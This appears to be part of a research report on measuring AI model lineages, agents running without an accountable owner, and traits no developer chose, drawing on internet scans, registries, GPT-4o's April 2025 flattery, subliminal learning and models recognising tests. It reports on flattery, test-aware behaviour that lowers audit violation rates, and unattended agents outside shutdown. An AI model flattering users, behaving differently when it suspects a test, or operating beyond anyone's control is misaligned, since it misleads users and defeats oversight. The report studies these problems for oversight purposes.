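The effective number of lineages is one divided by the sum of their squared population shares. It is 10 for ten equal lineages, but 1.2 if one lineage has 91% of the population and the other nine have 1% each. A fall in this number is a reason to examine the traits of the growing lineage, but the cause may be advertising or a low price. A high number does not guarantee variety, since many apparently separate lineages may have learned from the same teacher model.

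The third measure is the number of **generations since the last documented human choice**, counted separately for each trait. Suppose a developer publishes a target for flattery and trains a model to meet it. A hobbyist then fine-tunes the model for legal work, someone else merges the result with another model to top a leaderboard, and a company trains the merged model on its support tickets. The count for flattery is three, even though people made all three changes. A line 40 generations deep could have a count of zero if its latest developer set a target for the trait, so depth alone is a poor measure of lost control. Software-generated text in a model card should not count as a choice.

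**Growth rates** matter most for measuring selection, because they supply the fitness values. Let *n*ᵢ be the number of running copies of system *i* at the start of a period, *m*ⱼ the number of copies of system *j* at the end, and *a*ᵢⱼ the share of *j*'s descent that comes from *i*. The growth factor of *i* is

$$w_i=\frac{1}{n_i}\sum_j a_{ij}\,m_j$$

Suppose models A and B start with 100 copies each. At the end of the period, there are 80 copies of A, 40 of B, 60 of a fine-tune of A, and 100 of an equal merge of A and B. If half of the merged copies are credited to each parent, A's growth factor is (80 + 60 + 50)/100 = 1.9 and B's is (40 + 50)/100 = 0.9.

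Shortcuts in the data can distort these values. *Towards Imputation of Pre-Trained Language Model Metadata using Semantic Fingerprinting* (2026) keeps only the most downloaded parent of each merge, to avoid counting the merge several times. If that parent were A, the growth factors would become 2.4 and 0.4, doubling the gap between the models. Another error occurs when model cards name only the root, because its children's offspring are then counted as its own and long lines of descent look short.

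Wei and colleagues measure whether later developers build on a new model or on its parent. For the 90 days after a model's release, they count the models that derive only from it (*X*), only from its parent (*Z*), or from both (*Y*), and calculate (*X* − *Z*)/(*X* + *Y* + *Z*). The average was −0.53, so most new models did not displace their parents. But a negative score is likely when the parent is popular. If a parent gains 100 other children while each child gains five of its own, every child scores about −0.90, even though the children together have five times as many offspring as the parent.

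The number of running copies is the hardest part of the growth formula to fill in. The number of uploads is a poor substitute, because many models have almost no users. *Economies of Open Intelligence* (Longpre, Akiki and colleagues, 2025) reports that models with fewer than 200 downloads made up more than half of the models on Hugging Face but only 2.4% of the downloads.

Download counts are a better measure but still misleading. Automated software keeps fetching some old models that hardly anyone uses, so Longpre and colleagues count at most one download per user per day and, for some analyses, only downloads within a year of a model's creation. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) describes a text classifier with over 655,000 downloads, for which they found 594 references in public code and 82 public applications on Hugging Face. Private use could account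 for some of the difference, but we can't tell how much from download counts. Closed models have no public downloads, so estimating their fitness would require usage records from the companies that run them.

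## Counting deployments without an accountable owner

A family tree can show which model a running agent descends from, but not whether anyone is responsible for it. If nobody is, nobody will retrain it, replace it or switch it off when its behaviour goes wrong. A growing number of such agents would put more of the population outside human design. This would not prove selection, because agents that are never copied don't influence the next generation, however many there are.

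### What belongs in the count

A deployment belongs in the count if it meets three conditions:

1. It is active, meaning that it has taken at least one action in the past 30 days.
2. It can affect things outside itself, for example by sending messages, running code, spending money or launching other agents.
3. No identifiable party can both stop it and answer for it.

An accountable owner must be able to switch the agent off and must also answer for what it does. A cloud company can switch off an agent on its servers, but it does not normally answer for what customers' agents do. An auditor might allow 30 days to find a responsible party, with a court order if necessary, then ask that party to pause the agent for a minute and accept responsibility in writing. The pause checks that the party still controls the agent, since someone may sincerely claim an agent they can no longer log in to.

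The auditor also has to decide what counts as one deployment. *IDs for AI Systems* (Chan, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) uses "instances", each roughly equivalent to one chat session. By that measure, an agent that opened a new session every hour would count 720 times in 30 days. For this count, it seems better to treat all sessions that share instructions, memory and login credentials as one deployment, since one order would normally stop them all.

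Three other situations are easy to confuse with having no owner:

| Situation | What is missing | Could a responsible party stop it? |
|---|---|---|
| Anonymous | Public knowledge of who the owner is | Yes |
| Abandoned | The owner's attention | Yes, once reminded |
| Unregistered | An entry in an official list | Yes |
| Ownerless | Anyone who both controls it and answers for it | No |

An agent that sorts a company's invoices is abandoned if the employee who set it up has left and nobody reads its output, but it still has an owner if the company pays the bill and could cancel the account. It would become ownerless if the company dissolved and the agent kept running on overlooked prepaid credit.

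A hobbyist's agent that posts under a pseudonym from a home computer may be anonymous and unregistered. It still has an owner, because the hobbyist can unplug the computer and a court could probably trace the connection. If strangers launch copies from the hobbyist's template, each stranger owns the copy they launched.

A program that pays its own hosting bill, for example by selling translations for cryptocurrency, is harder to classify. It has an owner as long as its maker keeps the password and an investigator can find the maker. If the maker deletes the password and vanishes, the program is ownerless, even though the hosting company could still switch it off. Auditors should record separately whether the hosting company can do this, because an ownerless program that the company can stop is much less worrying than one that can move elsewhere.

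Some owners hide so well that no court can find them. Their agents meet the third condition even though a person may be directing every step. Auditors should report the ownerless share as a range. If an auditor examines 1,000 deployments, finds responsible owners for 900, confirms that 30 have none and cannot determine whether the other 70 do, the ownerless share is between 3% and 10%.

### Agent identifiers

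The most direct way to find an agent's owner would be to look in the agent's own messages. Chan and colleagues propose that the company running a system for its users give each instance an ID, made up of a unique string and a set of attributes, which are facts about the instance. They tentatively suggest starting with three attributes: the developer's documentation of the system, a database of past incidents, and the IDs of any instances that created this one or that it created.

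The user's name is not on that list. They think including it may be appropriate only where the stakes are high, such as when an AI system operates critical infrastructure. Otherwise, an investigator would use the ID to find the company and the company's records to find the user. Links between instances would help. In one of their scenarios, a scammer's agent launches sub-agents through several AI companies to make phone calls, and an investigator can follow the links from each sub-agent back to the original agent and its user.

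An ID is useful as evidence only if nobody can alter it in transit, forge it, or attach it to a different agent. Digital signatures can guard against much of this, but few agents use them. Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026), in *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, examined 30 prominent agents and found that only ChatGPT Agent signed its requests to websites. Seven published stable names and network addresses that websites could use to recognise them, while six presented themselves as ordinary Chrome browsers. ChatGPT Agent's signature identifies the product but not the person using it.

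People who run their own agents have no company to issue an ID. Chan and colleagues suggest giving them an automated service modelled on Let's Encrypt, which gives websites free security certificates. But Let's Encrypt checks only that an applicant controls a web address, not who the applicant is. A program that paid its own hosting bill could apply to such a service by itself, so an ID would not prove that the program had an owner.

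An owner can also disappear while the ID stays valid. *Who Governs the Machine?* (2026), a proposal for managing machine identities, recommends a designated human owner who is accountable in practice. An issuer could test this by letting IDs expire every 90 days unless a person renewed them. It could then keep a running count of agents still active under expired IDs, since those deployments would probably be unattended.

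Standards bodies are working on parts of this problem. In February 2026, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published Booth, Fisher and colleagues' *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (2026), a draft plan for a project on agent identity. The project would adapt existing standards such as OAuth, which lets a program use someone's account without their password, and SPIFFE, which issues cryptographic identities to running software. The paper drew more than 600 formal responses, according to Galluzzo's *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* (2026).

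The NIST project will deal first with agents inside organisations and will leave out external agents from untrusted sources. This is a sensible place to begin, since organisations can see and control their own agents, but the external agents are the most likely to have no owner. Even inside organisations, the work is at an early stage. PYMNTS's *US Intelligence Chief Calls for Digital IDs for AI Agents* (2026) reports that the intelligence official Doug Cossa said in August that the US government had no unified system for identifying AI agents across its agencies. *AI Identity* (2026), a review of the field, found no technical standard that covers the whole life of a delegation, starting when a person gives an agent authority.

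### Registries

A register lists systems whose owners reported them, so it will almost never contain an ownerless one. Investigators can still use it to rule out agents that have owners. If they have observed 1,000 agents and matched 300 to current entries, they can concentrate on the other 700.

The European Union's AI Act requires providers of certain high-risk systems, such as software that screens job applicants, to register them in a public database. *Law at the Speed of AI* (2026) describes this as a first step covering a narrow class of systems. Private companies that use a registered system generally do not have to register, so one entry could represent thousands of deployments. The requirement was due to take effect in August 2026, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying the high-risk rules until as late as December 2027.

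China requires companies to file public generative AI services with the authorities if the services could influence public opinion. The Cyberspace Administration of China had recorded 302 such services by the end of 2024. These filings name a responsible company, but they cover services, not the separate agents that customers build with them. They would also normally omit a company's internal agents and a hobbyist's home system.

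The AI Agent Index is a research project, not an official register. Its compilers chose 30 agents from 95 candidates because they were publicly available, general-purpose and prominent enough, for instance because the developer was worth at least $1 billion. Every product in the index therefore has a known developer. The index is more useful for showing how control can become unclear after a sale. Staufer and colleagues found that when businesses built their own agents on a platform, neither the business nor the platform could fully see or control what the other contributed. They also found no documented way to stop four of the 30 agents, although whoever runs the computer could presumably shut it down.

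The legal scholar Kevin Werbach has proposed a fuller register, which *Law at the Speed of AI* compares with company registration. Basic registration would give an agent a unique identifier. Standard registration would also record its function, responsible deployer, data access and degree of autonomy, and would offer legal protections in return. If regulators checked the entries against company registers every month, they could spot agents still running after their registered owner had dissolved. This might be the only way a register could find ownerless agents directly.

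### Cloud and model accounts

Most agents need a rented computer, a rented model or both, and somebody has to open the account. Cloud companies hold the customer's name, payment details and usage records, while model companies can see which accounts send requests and how often. Together they could look for accounts that have been active for 90 days with no human login and no reply to repeated messages. Some of these accounts may still have an accountable owner, since a well-run automated service may need no attention for months.

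Account records are weakest where someone has a reason to hide. A stolen card puts a false name on the account, and a reseller may stand between the cloud company and the real customer. An agent on a home computer has no cloud account, and if it runs an open-weight model, it has no model account either. An agent that pays from its own wallet creates another gap, because its payments can still go through long after anyone has stopped monitoring it.

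In January 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed making American cloud companies verify the identity of their foreign customers. The proposal does not appear to have become a final rule, so companies still largely decide for themselves how thoroughly to check their customers. US investigators can subpoena a customer's name, address and means of payment, but only after they have identified a suspect account, and academic researchers have no subpoena power. A count based on these records would require companies to search their own accounts and share the totals.

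### What internet scans have found

Researchers can also look for AI systems by sending a short request to every public internet address and recording which ones answer. The best evidence concerns Ollama, free software for running open-weight models. Ollama does not require a password, and some common ways of installing it leave it open to the internet.

For *Ollama in the Wild* (2026), Xu, Li and colleagues scanned for Ollama servers almost every day from February 2025 to February 2026. They requested only each server's version and its list of models. The number of addresses that answered rose from 10,473 on the first day to 16,059 on the last. Over the year, 152,137 different addresses answered, 26% of them on only one day each.

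SentinelLABS's *Silent Brothers* describes a separate project in which two security groups recorded 175,108 hosts in 130 countries over 293 days. About 13% of the hosts accounted for nearly 76% of the observations. About 48% of hosts advertised "tool calling", the ability to produce instructions for other software.

These scans counted model servers, not agents. A server waits for requests, and a model that supports tool calling can't use any tools until another program connects it to them. The 48% shows only that those hosts have such a model, although SentinelLABS treats it as evidence that they are set up to act. Neither scan therefore establishes how many servers meet the second condition for the count.

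The scans provide even less information about ownership. Xu and colleagues looked up each address in the public records that attach names to internet addresses and found no name for 57% of them. Many of the names they found belonged to a cloud or hosting company. Only 9% of the addresses had a custom name, the kind most likely to lead to whoever ran the server. SentinelLABS could not assign nearly a fifth of hosts to a type of network, and it calls this share of the infrastructure anonymous. This figure doesn't measure how many hosts have untraceable users, because an internet provider may know who pays for one of these connections, and a host on a well-known network may have an untraceable user.

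Xu and colleagues found stronger signs of neglect. They took addresses running software older than a given security fix and checked them again at the end of the study. Depending on the fix, between 0.4% and 2.9% had upgraded, while 30% to 65% had disappeared. Many operators seem to install a server and leave it alone, which suggests abandonment, although an operator who never upgrades may still use the server every day.

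Scans also miss servers behind firewalls or passwords. The Nankai University team checked only the port, or numbered channel, that Ollama uses by default. For *Ollama Drama*, Censys searched every port and found about 10,600 servers, more than a quarter of them on a non-default port. If that share also held on the last day of the university study, there were at least 21,400 open servers rather than 16,059.

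### Estimating what nobody has seen

Two incomplete counts can give an estimate of what both missed. Ecologists use this method, called capture–recapture, to count fish. They mark the fish in one catch, release them and see what share of a second catch is marked.

Suppose one scan finds 400 ownerless deployments, a second finds 300, and 60 appear in both. The second scan found 60 of the 400 that the first had found, or 15%. If it also found 15% of all the ownerless deployments, then its 300 are 15% of 2,000. With *n*₁ and *n*₂ as the two counts and *m* as the overlap, the estimate is

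$$\hat N=\frac{n_1n_2}{m}=\frac{400\times300}{60}=2000$$

The scans saw 640 different deployments between them, so about 1,360 remain unseen. Chance alone gives a 95% range of roughly 1,600 to 2,400.

That range does not account for systems that neither scan could find. If 3,000 ownerless deployments exist and 1,000 of them sit behind firewalls, only 2,000 are reachable. The first scan finds a fifth of those and the second finds 15%, with an expected overlap of 60. These are the same figures as before, so the estimate is still 2,000, which is too low by a third. A milder form of the problem arises whenever the systems that are easy for one scan to find are also easy for the other, because the overlap is then larger than it would be for independent scans. This error is particularly unwelcome because agents that can avoid detection are probably the ones that matter most.

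Other errors push the estimate up. If the teams matched deployments by internet address and half of the 60 shared ones changed address between the scans, the overlap would fall to 30 and the estimate would double to 4,000. This is a realistic danger, since about 6% of the addresses in the Ollama study changed from one day to the next. An estimate will also be too high if one scan concentrates on cloud companies and the other on home connections.

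Mistakes about ownership can distort the count more than either problem. Suppose scans find 10,000 agents, of which 100 have no owner, and the ownership test wrongly labels 2% of the rest as ownerless. It will mislabel 198 agents, so about two thirds of those it labels ownerless will have owners. If both teams use the same test, both lists may contain the same mistakes.

Researchers could check for some of these problems by planting decoys. They might set up 50 agents on open connections and 50 behind firewalls, then see which each scan finds. If the scans find 45 of the agents on open connections and none behind firewalls, the final estimate should cover only agents on open connections. A third list from another kind of source, such as cloud accounts, would also help because it could include systems that no scan can reach.

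The two large Ollama studies cannot yet supply such an estimate, even for model servers, because neither reports how many servers appear in both. Xu and colleagues keep the addresses private to protect the people running the servers. If both totals refer to addresses, the two teams together saw between 175,108 and 327,245 distinct addresses, depending on how many both teams found.

### The precedent of abandoned botnets

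Security researchers have counted ownerless software for years. The hijacked computers in a botnet usually get their orders by contacting certain web addresses. Researchers who gain control of those addresses can count the machines that contact them, a technique known as sinkholing.

Conficker, a worm that began infecting Windows computers in 2008, shows how long such software can last. Each infected computer had an owner who could have unplugged it, but nobody was accountable for the worm itself. *Post-Mortem of a Zombie* (Asghari, Ciere and van Eeten, 2015) reports, from sinkhole records, that nearly a million machines were still infected after six years, although the attackers had abandoned the network. The paper found that national clean-up centres had no visible effect.

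In 2023 the French security company Sekoia paid $7 to take over an abandoned internet address that a version of the PlugX worm still contacted for instructions. Between 90,000 and 100,000 internet addresses connected to it every day, and about 2.5 million did over six months. Sekoia could have told the infected machines to delete the worm, but it left that decision to national authorities because the computers belonged to other people. Abandoned software can therefore still lack an accountable owner after someone gains the ability to stop it.

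Botnet research also shows why internet addresses are a poor unit for counting machines. Researchers who took over the Torpig botnet for ten days in 2009 saw more than 1.2 million addresses but only about 180,000 infected machines. They could tell the machines apart because each one sent its own identifier. The 152,137 addresses in the Ollama study may likewise represent far fewer servers.

Many ownerless agents would depend on shared services, even if they did not necessarily all contact one address. When a company retires a model, for example, attentive owners switch their agents to a new one, so the company could count the accounts that keep requesting the old model for months afterwards. This would work much like a sinkhole, but it would count abandoned agents along with ownerless ones and miss any that ran their own models.

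### The cost to privacy

Compulsory IDs would make the count easier, but they could reveal a lot about the people who use agents. Flanagan (2026), in *What Exactly Are We Identifying When We Identify an AI Agent?*, gives the example of someone who asks an agent for a cheap flight that suits a medical condition and gets them to a job interview without their employer finding out. An airline could learn much more from that request than from a visit to its website. Flanagan worries most about identifiers that let different services link one person's activities.

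Chan and colleagues raise similar concerns about their own proposal. The times and details of an agent's actions may be enough to identify its user, even if the ID contains no name. Hackers could steal the database that links IDs to accounts, and governments could demand access to it. A long-lasting ID would also give advertisers and political campaigns a fixed target. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) adds that attackers could use IDs to single out agents and their users.

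Mandatory IDs would also mainly burden law-abiding users, because an ownerless agent has nobody to punish for breaking the rule. The rule would affect such an agent only if banks, phone companies and other services refused to deal with it, which is a reason to require IDs there rather than everywhere. Chan and colleagues recommend limited experiments, mainly where agents move money or contact people, and would still let agents without an ID use services, perhaps at a lower rate.

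The count needs far less information than a criminal investigation. A service only has to know that a verified person has accepted responsibility for the agent and has recently shown that they can stop it. An issuer could certify this and disclose the person's name only under a court order. As Flanagan points out, proof of an agent's authority does not have to identify who granted it.

Privacy still conflicts with accuracy. The best protection against tracking is to give an agent a different ID for every service, but then two services cannot tell when they have seen the same agent, which capture–recapture requires. A national statistics office could match a small sample of IDs a few times a year, publish the totals and delete the links. The estimate would be less precise than one from a permanent public register, but that seems reasonable in exchange for not recording what everyone's agents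 do.

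## Detecting traits that no developer chose

Even an agent with a known owner may have traits that neither the owner nor the developer chose. To identify such a trait, an investigator has to show that it changed between two versions and that nobody intended the change. These two findings don't establish that selection caused the change.

### Four grades of intent

A change in a trait can have one of four grades:

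- **Intended:** the developer aimed for the change before making it.
- **Foreseen and accepted:** the developer expected the change as a side effect and went ahead.
- **Noticed and tolerated:** staff discovered the change after it had happened and left it in place.
- **Unnoticed:** nobody at the developer knew about it.

A single update can produce traits of more than one grade. In January 2026, according to OpenAI's *Model Release Notes*, the company shortened the time GPT-5.2 spent reasoning in its Standard and Light settings because users preferred faster answers. The update also mistakenly shortened reasoning in the Extended setting, and OpenAI restored it 25 days later, on February 4. The change to Standard was intended, while the change to Extended seems to have gone unnoticed for at least part of that time. If the faster answers also contained more errors, and OpenAI had expected them,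 those errors would count as foreseen and accepted.

Only the first two grades count as chosen. Tolerated traits are hard to grade because nobody chose them when they appeared, but somebody may later decide to keep them. Grading each change between versions therefore seems better than giving a trait one permanent grade.

An auditor could report the share of detected changes that were not predicted in any document written before the release. The developer holds most of these documents. If it can produce them for 28 of 40 detected changes, the other 12, or 30%, were not chosen. The figure will usually be too low for the newest version, because some of the changes the developer missed will not have been found yet.

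### Specifications as dated evidence

The best public evidence that a developer intended a change in its models' behavior is a specification published before the change. Chan's *Transparency into Model Spec Adherence* names only OpenAI and Anthropic as having published one. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) describes the company's specification as a target, usually zero to three months ahead of how its models behave. Somebody intended a trait if an earlier version listed it as a goal, but the company can hardly claim the trait as policy if an earlier version discouraged it.

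On October 3, 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-5 Instant to recognise and support people in distress more reliably, but it did not add guidance on delusions and mania to the Model Spec until October 27. Someone who consulted only the Model Spec might have classed part of the earlier change as unintended, although the October 3 release note shows that OpenAI wanted it.

Specifications also leave a great deal out. *Stress-Testing Model Specs Reveals Character Differences among Language Models* (2025) used a list of 3,307 values that Claude models express in ordinary conversations, which is far more detailed than a typical specification. Askell and colleagues wrote Anthropic's constitution for general-access Claude models and acknowledge that some specialised models do not fully fit it. But a trait missing from a public specification may still have been intended, because OpenAI, for example, leaves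 some internal policy details out of its public document.

Principles can also conflict. Xie, Pawagi and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting Inconsistencies in Model Specifications with LLM-as-Verifier Reasoning*, divided the OpenAI Model Spec into 405 rules and used an AI model to look for pairs that no response could satisfy together. The model reported 13 candidate pairs, of which the researchers confirmed five by hand. In one case, a user asks an assistant to add comments to code that contains a syntax error and to return only the code. One rule requires the assistant to leave everything else unchanged, while another requires code that runs. Whether the assistant fixes the error or leaves it, somebody could cite a rule as evidence that the developer intended the behaviour.

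A developer may also rewrite the document after training. When training produces behaviour that conflicts with the Model Spec, OpenAI treats this as a serious bug and changes either the behaviour or the Model Spec. Changing the Model Spec is a reasonable way to maintain a policy, but it can make a trait that nobody chose look deliberate. An investigator should therefore use the version in force before training. Outsiders may be unable to do this because they do not know which version OpenAI used to train a given model, as Xie and colleagues point out. Anthropic also expects to make important changes to its constitution, and *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution* notes that the company has not explained who must approve them.

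Chan warns that pressure to demonstrate adherence to specifications could lead developers to write vaguer ones or drop the behaviours that are hardest to achieve. Those changes would also make specifications weaker evidence of what developers intended, since almost any trait is compatible with a sufficiently vague rule.

### Testing models against their specifications

In March 2026, Guo and Wolfe gave successive OpenAI models the same 596 prompts, covering 225 clauses of the Model Spec (*Introducing Model Spec Evals*). GPT-5 Thinking graded each response five times on a scale from 1 to 7, and a response passed if the median grade was 6 or 7.

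| Model | Responses that passed |
|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 72% |
| o3 | 80% |
| GPT-5 Instant | 82% |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 89% |
| GPT-5.3 Instant | 84% |
| GPT-5.4 Thinking | 87% |

The rise from 72% to 87% is much too large to be chance, but the gap between 87% and 89% could be. The highest score also went to the model that did the grading, which may have favoured its own answers. Guo and Wolfe expected some improvement because they judged older models by a newer Model Spec. GPT-4o may have failed some prompts by breaking rules that did not exist when OpenAI trained it. To find out which of its traits were unintended, an investigator would have to grade it against the rules that applied when it was trained.

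In *How Well Do Models Follow Their Constitutions?*, an AI auditor held long conversations designed to make models break their developers' rules. The paper divided Anthropic's constitution into 205 testable rules and OpenAI's Model Spec into 197. The violation rate fell from 15.0% for Claude Sonnet 4 to 2.0% for Sonnet 4.6, and from 11.7% for GPT-4o to 3.6% for GPT-5.2. With one conversation per rule, 2.0% is only about four violations, so Sonnet 4.6's true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.5% to 5%, which is still a clear improvement over Sonnet 4.

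These results are evidence that human design increasingly determines the traits developers write down. Earlier models followed their developers' specifications less closely. In *SpecEval* (2025), which audited 16 models, Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored 84% on Anthropic's constitution and GPT-4.1 scored 79% on OpenAI's Model Spec.

Overall scores can hide changes in single traits, because 596 prompts for 225 clauses is an average of fewer than three per clause. Some behaviours may have no test at all. Chan found that OpenAI's safety report for GPT-5.3 Codex covered destructive actions on data but did not clearly test whether the model stopped to ask for approval when it should. A test derived from a specification will also rarely find a trait that its writers never thought about. To look for such traits, an investigator can run the same everyday prompts on successive versions and compare measurable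 features such as response length, word frequencies and how often the model agrees with the user.

### GPT-4o's flattery in April 2025

The best-known case of a trait that a developer had explicitly discouraged appeared in an April 2025 update to GPT-4o. OpenAI finished rolling it out on April 25 and began withdrawing it on April 28. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

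OpenAI's early explanation, in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), is that the update combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. Together, the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery.

OpenAI staff had discussed the risk of flattery in GPT-4o for a while, and the Model Spec discouraged flattery. Some expert testers thought the new version felt slightly off. But no test in the release process tracked flattery, results from the existing tests looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the model. OpenAI released it and later called that the wrong decision.

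The flattery is best classed as "unnoticed", because OpenAI did not intend it and does not appear to have knowingly accepted it, although the testers had sensed that something was wrong. The specification was clear, so a flattery test could have caught the problem before release. Flattery may also have helped the update get released, since approval in the trial counted in the update's favour, but OpenAI's account does not establish this.

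Monitoring after release can catch what such tests miss. In June 2025, OpenAI deployed a version of its o4-mini model meant to improve the length of the model's responses, but withdrew it less than a week later because automated monitoring had detected more content flags.

### Traits hidden in unrelated training data

A developer can inspect every example in a training set and still pass on a trait without seeing it. In subliminal learning, a student model picks up a trait from a teacher model's outputs, even though the outputs are unrelated to the trait. *You Didn't Have to Say It like That* (Gisler, He and Qiu, 2026) describes the original experiment by Cloud and colleagues (2025). A model instructed to love owls generated sequences of numbers. After training on those numbers, a copy of the same model named owls as its favourite animal 48 percentage points more often than before.

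Gisler and colleagues instructed a teacher model, GPT-4.1 nano, to love a particular animal and had it paraphrase 1,000 sentences on unrelated subjects. Filters removed inaccurate paraphrases and words associated with the animal. The researchers then trained a second copy of the model on the results. Compared with a copy trained on a neutral teacher's paraphrases, its preference for the teacher's animal was 19.1 points higher for dolphins and 11.1 points higher for eagles. The dolphin effect was still 18.1 points when the original sentences insulted dolphins, even though anyone reading that training data would have expected the opposite.

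Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, found subliminal learning fragile. LoRA is a form of fine-tuning that saves compute by training a small add-on instead of all of a model's weights. In their experiments on open-weight models, subliminal learning disappeared with full fine-tuning. It also usually required the same system prompt in training and testing. One student model, trained with a system prompt that called it ChatGPT, mentioned wolves in 98% of its answers when tested with that prompt, and in about 1% when tested with a prompt that called it Qwen.

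Fragility makes subliminal learning less likely to spread traits through large-scale training, but it also makes those traits easier to miss. An auditor who tested the student model that favored wolves with the wrong prompt would have missed the preference. The LoRA explanation may not apply to GPT-4.1 nano, because OpenAI does not disclose how its fine-tuning service works.

The effect is most consistent when the teacher and student derive from the same model. *Verbalizing Subliminal Learning Effects Using Text Optimization* (2026) cites evidence that traits can also pass between different models if the training questions cover many subjects. According to *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), students can acquire related traits besides the teacher's own, so testing only for the teacher's trait may miss part of the effect.

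Comparing the internals of parent and child can help detect such traits because it does not require reading the training data. *Subliminal Learning Is Steering Vector Distillation* (2026) identifies a single direction, or pattern of internal activity, that carries the trait in the student. Adding this pattern to the original model produced the trait, and removing it eliminated nearly all the effect. Nief and colleagues recovered most of the effect by activating the LoRA add-on only where the word "Qwen" appeared in the system prompt.

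In both cases, the researchers already knew which trait to look for. Two commercial releases may differ by months of training, so many internal patterns would probably change at once, and someone would have to work out what each one did. For closed models, only the developer could attempt this analysis.

### How the goblins spread

A harmless verbal habit in OpenAI's models is the best-documented case of an unchosen trait that persisted across versions. After the company launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% and "gremlin" by 52%, according to OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026). The company found this while investigating complaints that the model was overfamiliar. A safety researcher had seen the words and asked colleagues to include them in the check. Their frequency did not seem alarming at the time.

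GPT-5.4 brought a larger increase in mentions of goblins in March 2026, and a second investigation pointed to the "Nerdy" personality, an optional setting with a playful system prompt. Nerdy produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins, about 78 times as many per response as the rest of ChatGPT.

A reward meant to encourage the Nerdy style caused the models to mention goblins and gremlins more often. In 76.2% of the datasets OpenAI examined, this reward scored answers that mentioned either creature higher than other answers to the same problem. OpenAI applied the reward only when the Nerdy prompt was present, but mentions rose by nearly the same proportion when the prompt was absent. Some of the models' answers then became training data, which could reinforce the habit.

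OpenAI retired the Nerdy personality in March, removed the reward and filtered the training data, but GPT-5.5 was already in training by then. GPT-5.5 never had a Nerdy setting, yet it mentioned the creatures more than GPT-5.4 did. OpenAI had to instruct Codex, its coding agent, not to mention them.

OpenAI did not notice the goblin habit at first, then noticed it and apparently tolerated it. By the time GPT-5.5 appeared, OpenAI was trying to remove the habit, but it was still increasing. A test based on the Model Spec would probably have missed it, but counting words across model versions revealed it easily. A gradual change in the advice a model gives could spread through training data in the same way, but there might be no single word to count.

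### Models that recognise tests

Any behavioural test becomes less reliable if a model behaves differently when it recognises the test. Chan notes that the behaviour a test is meant to measure could become harder to elicit as models get better at recognising their situation, and suggests that monitoring models after release could help.

Suppose a model breaks a rule in 1% of conversations in which it considers that it may be in a test, and in 10% of all others. If it considers this in 90% of an audit's conversations, the audit will find a violation rate of about 1.9%. If it does so in only 5% of real conversations, the rate there will be nearly 10%. The auditor would also have little data for checking whether the model breaks the rule more often when it does not suspect a test, because an audit of 205 conversations would include only about 20 of that kind.

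This could also affect the encouraging results on adherence. *How Well Do Models Follow Their Constitutions?* cannot determine how much of the fall in violations came from training on the specification, from other improvements in training, or from models recognising the audit.

A rise in test-awareness from one version to the next would also be a trait change to grade. If a developer found the rise and released the model anyway, the grade "noticed and tolerated" would fit, unless internal documents showed that someone had expected it. But a high rate may be partly due to tests that are easy to recognise. To check, a developer could replay ordinary user conversations, with permission, and count how often each version mentions a test. If the rate also rises in these conversations, the models themselves have changed.

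### Telling a real change from chance

Suppose an investigator gives two versions of a chatbot 2,000 prompts each, and the share of flattering answers rises from 3.0% to 4.5%, or from 60 answers to 90. The usual test divides the difference by the amount that chance would typically produce:

$$z=\frac{p_2-p_1}{\sqrt{\bar p(1-\bar p)\left(\frac{1}{n_1}+\frac{1}{n_2}\right)}}=\frac{0.015}{0.0060}\approx2.5$$

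Here *p*₁ and *p*₂ are the two rates, *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of prompts, and *p̄* is the rate in both versions combined, 3.75%. If the true rate of flattery had not changed, a difference at least this large in either direction would occur about 1.2% of the time. The result is significant at the conventional 5% level, which corresponds to a *z* of 1.96.

But an investigator looking for traits that nobody chose can rarely name the right one in advance. If they measure 200 traits and none has changed, about ten will pass the 5% threshold by chance. The simplest fix, the Bonferroni correction, divides 5% by the number of traits. Each trait then has to pass a threshold of 0.025%, or a *z* of about 3.7, which the rise in flattery does not reach.

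Flattery may have risen even though the result failed the test. The data are compatible with a rise of anywhere from 0.3 to 2.7 percentage points, and a rise of 1.5 points would mean 1.5 million more flattering answers in every 100 million. The investigator would need about 6,500 prompts per version to have an 80% chance of detecting a true rise of that size at the stricter threshold.

It takes less testing to screen all 200 traits at the 5% threshold and then retest only those that pass, using fresh prompts. If 12 pass, the corrected threshold for the retest is a *z* of about 2.9. With 4,000 new prompts per version, a true rise of 1.5 points would typically give a *z* of about 3.5.

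Asking many different questions gives better evidence than repeating a few many times. Gisler and colleagues asked 50 questions 200 times each, for 10,000 answers per model. Preference for owls rose by 3.6 points. If all the answers had been independent, *z* would have been at least 5. The researchers instead calculated the change for each question and tested whether the average across the 50 questions differed from zero. By that test, a difference this large would occur by chance about 13% of the time, so the result was inconclusive.

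Detecting very rare traits requires data from real use. If "goblin" appeared in one answer in 10,000 and then became 175% more common, a test with 2,000 prompts would produce an average of 0.2 answers containing the word before the change and 0.55 after it. ChatGPT handles enough conversations for OpenAI to see such a rise clearly, but outsiders do not have that data.

Slow changes are easy to miss if investigators compare each version only with the one before. Suppose the share of flattering answers rises by 0.6 percentage points per version, from 3.0% in the first to 5.4% in the fifth. With 2,000 prompts per version, each step has a *z* of about 1, which looks like noise. Comparing the first version with the fifth gives a *z* of 3.8, enough to pass even the threshold corrected for testing 200 traits. Developers should save each version's answers to a fixed set of prompts before retiring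 it, so that investigators can later score them all with the same evaluator.

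## Showing that selection caused a trait to spread

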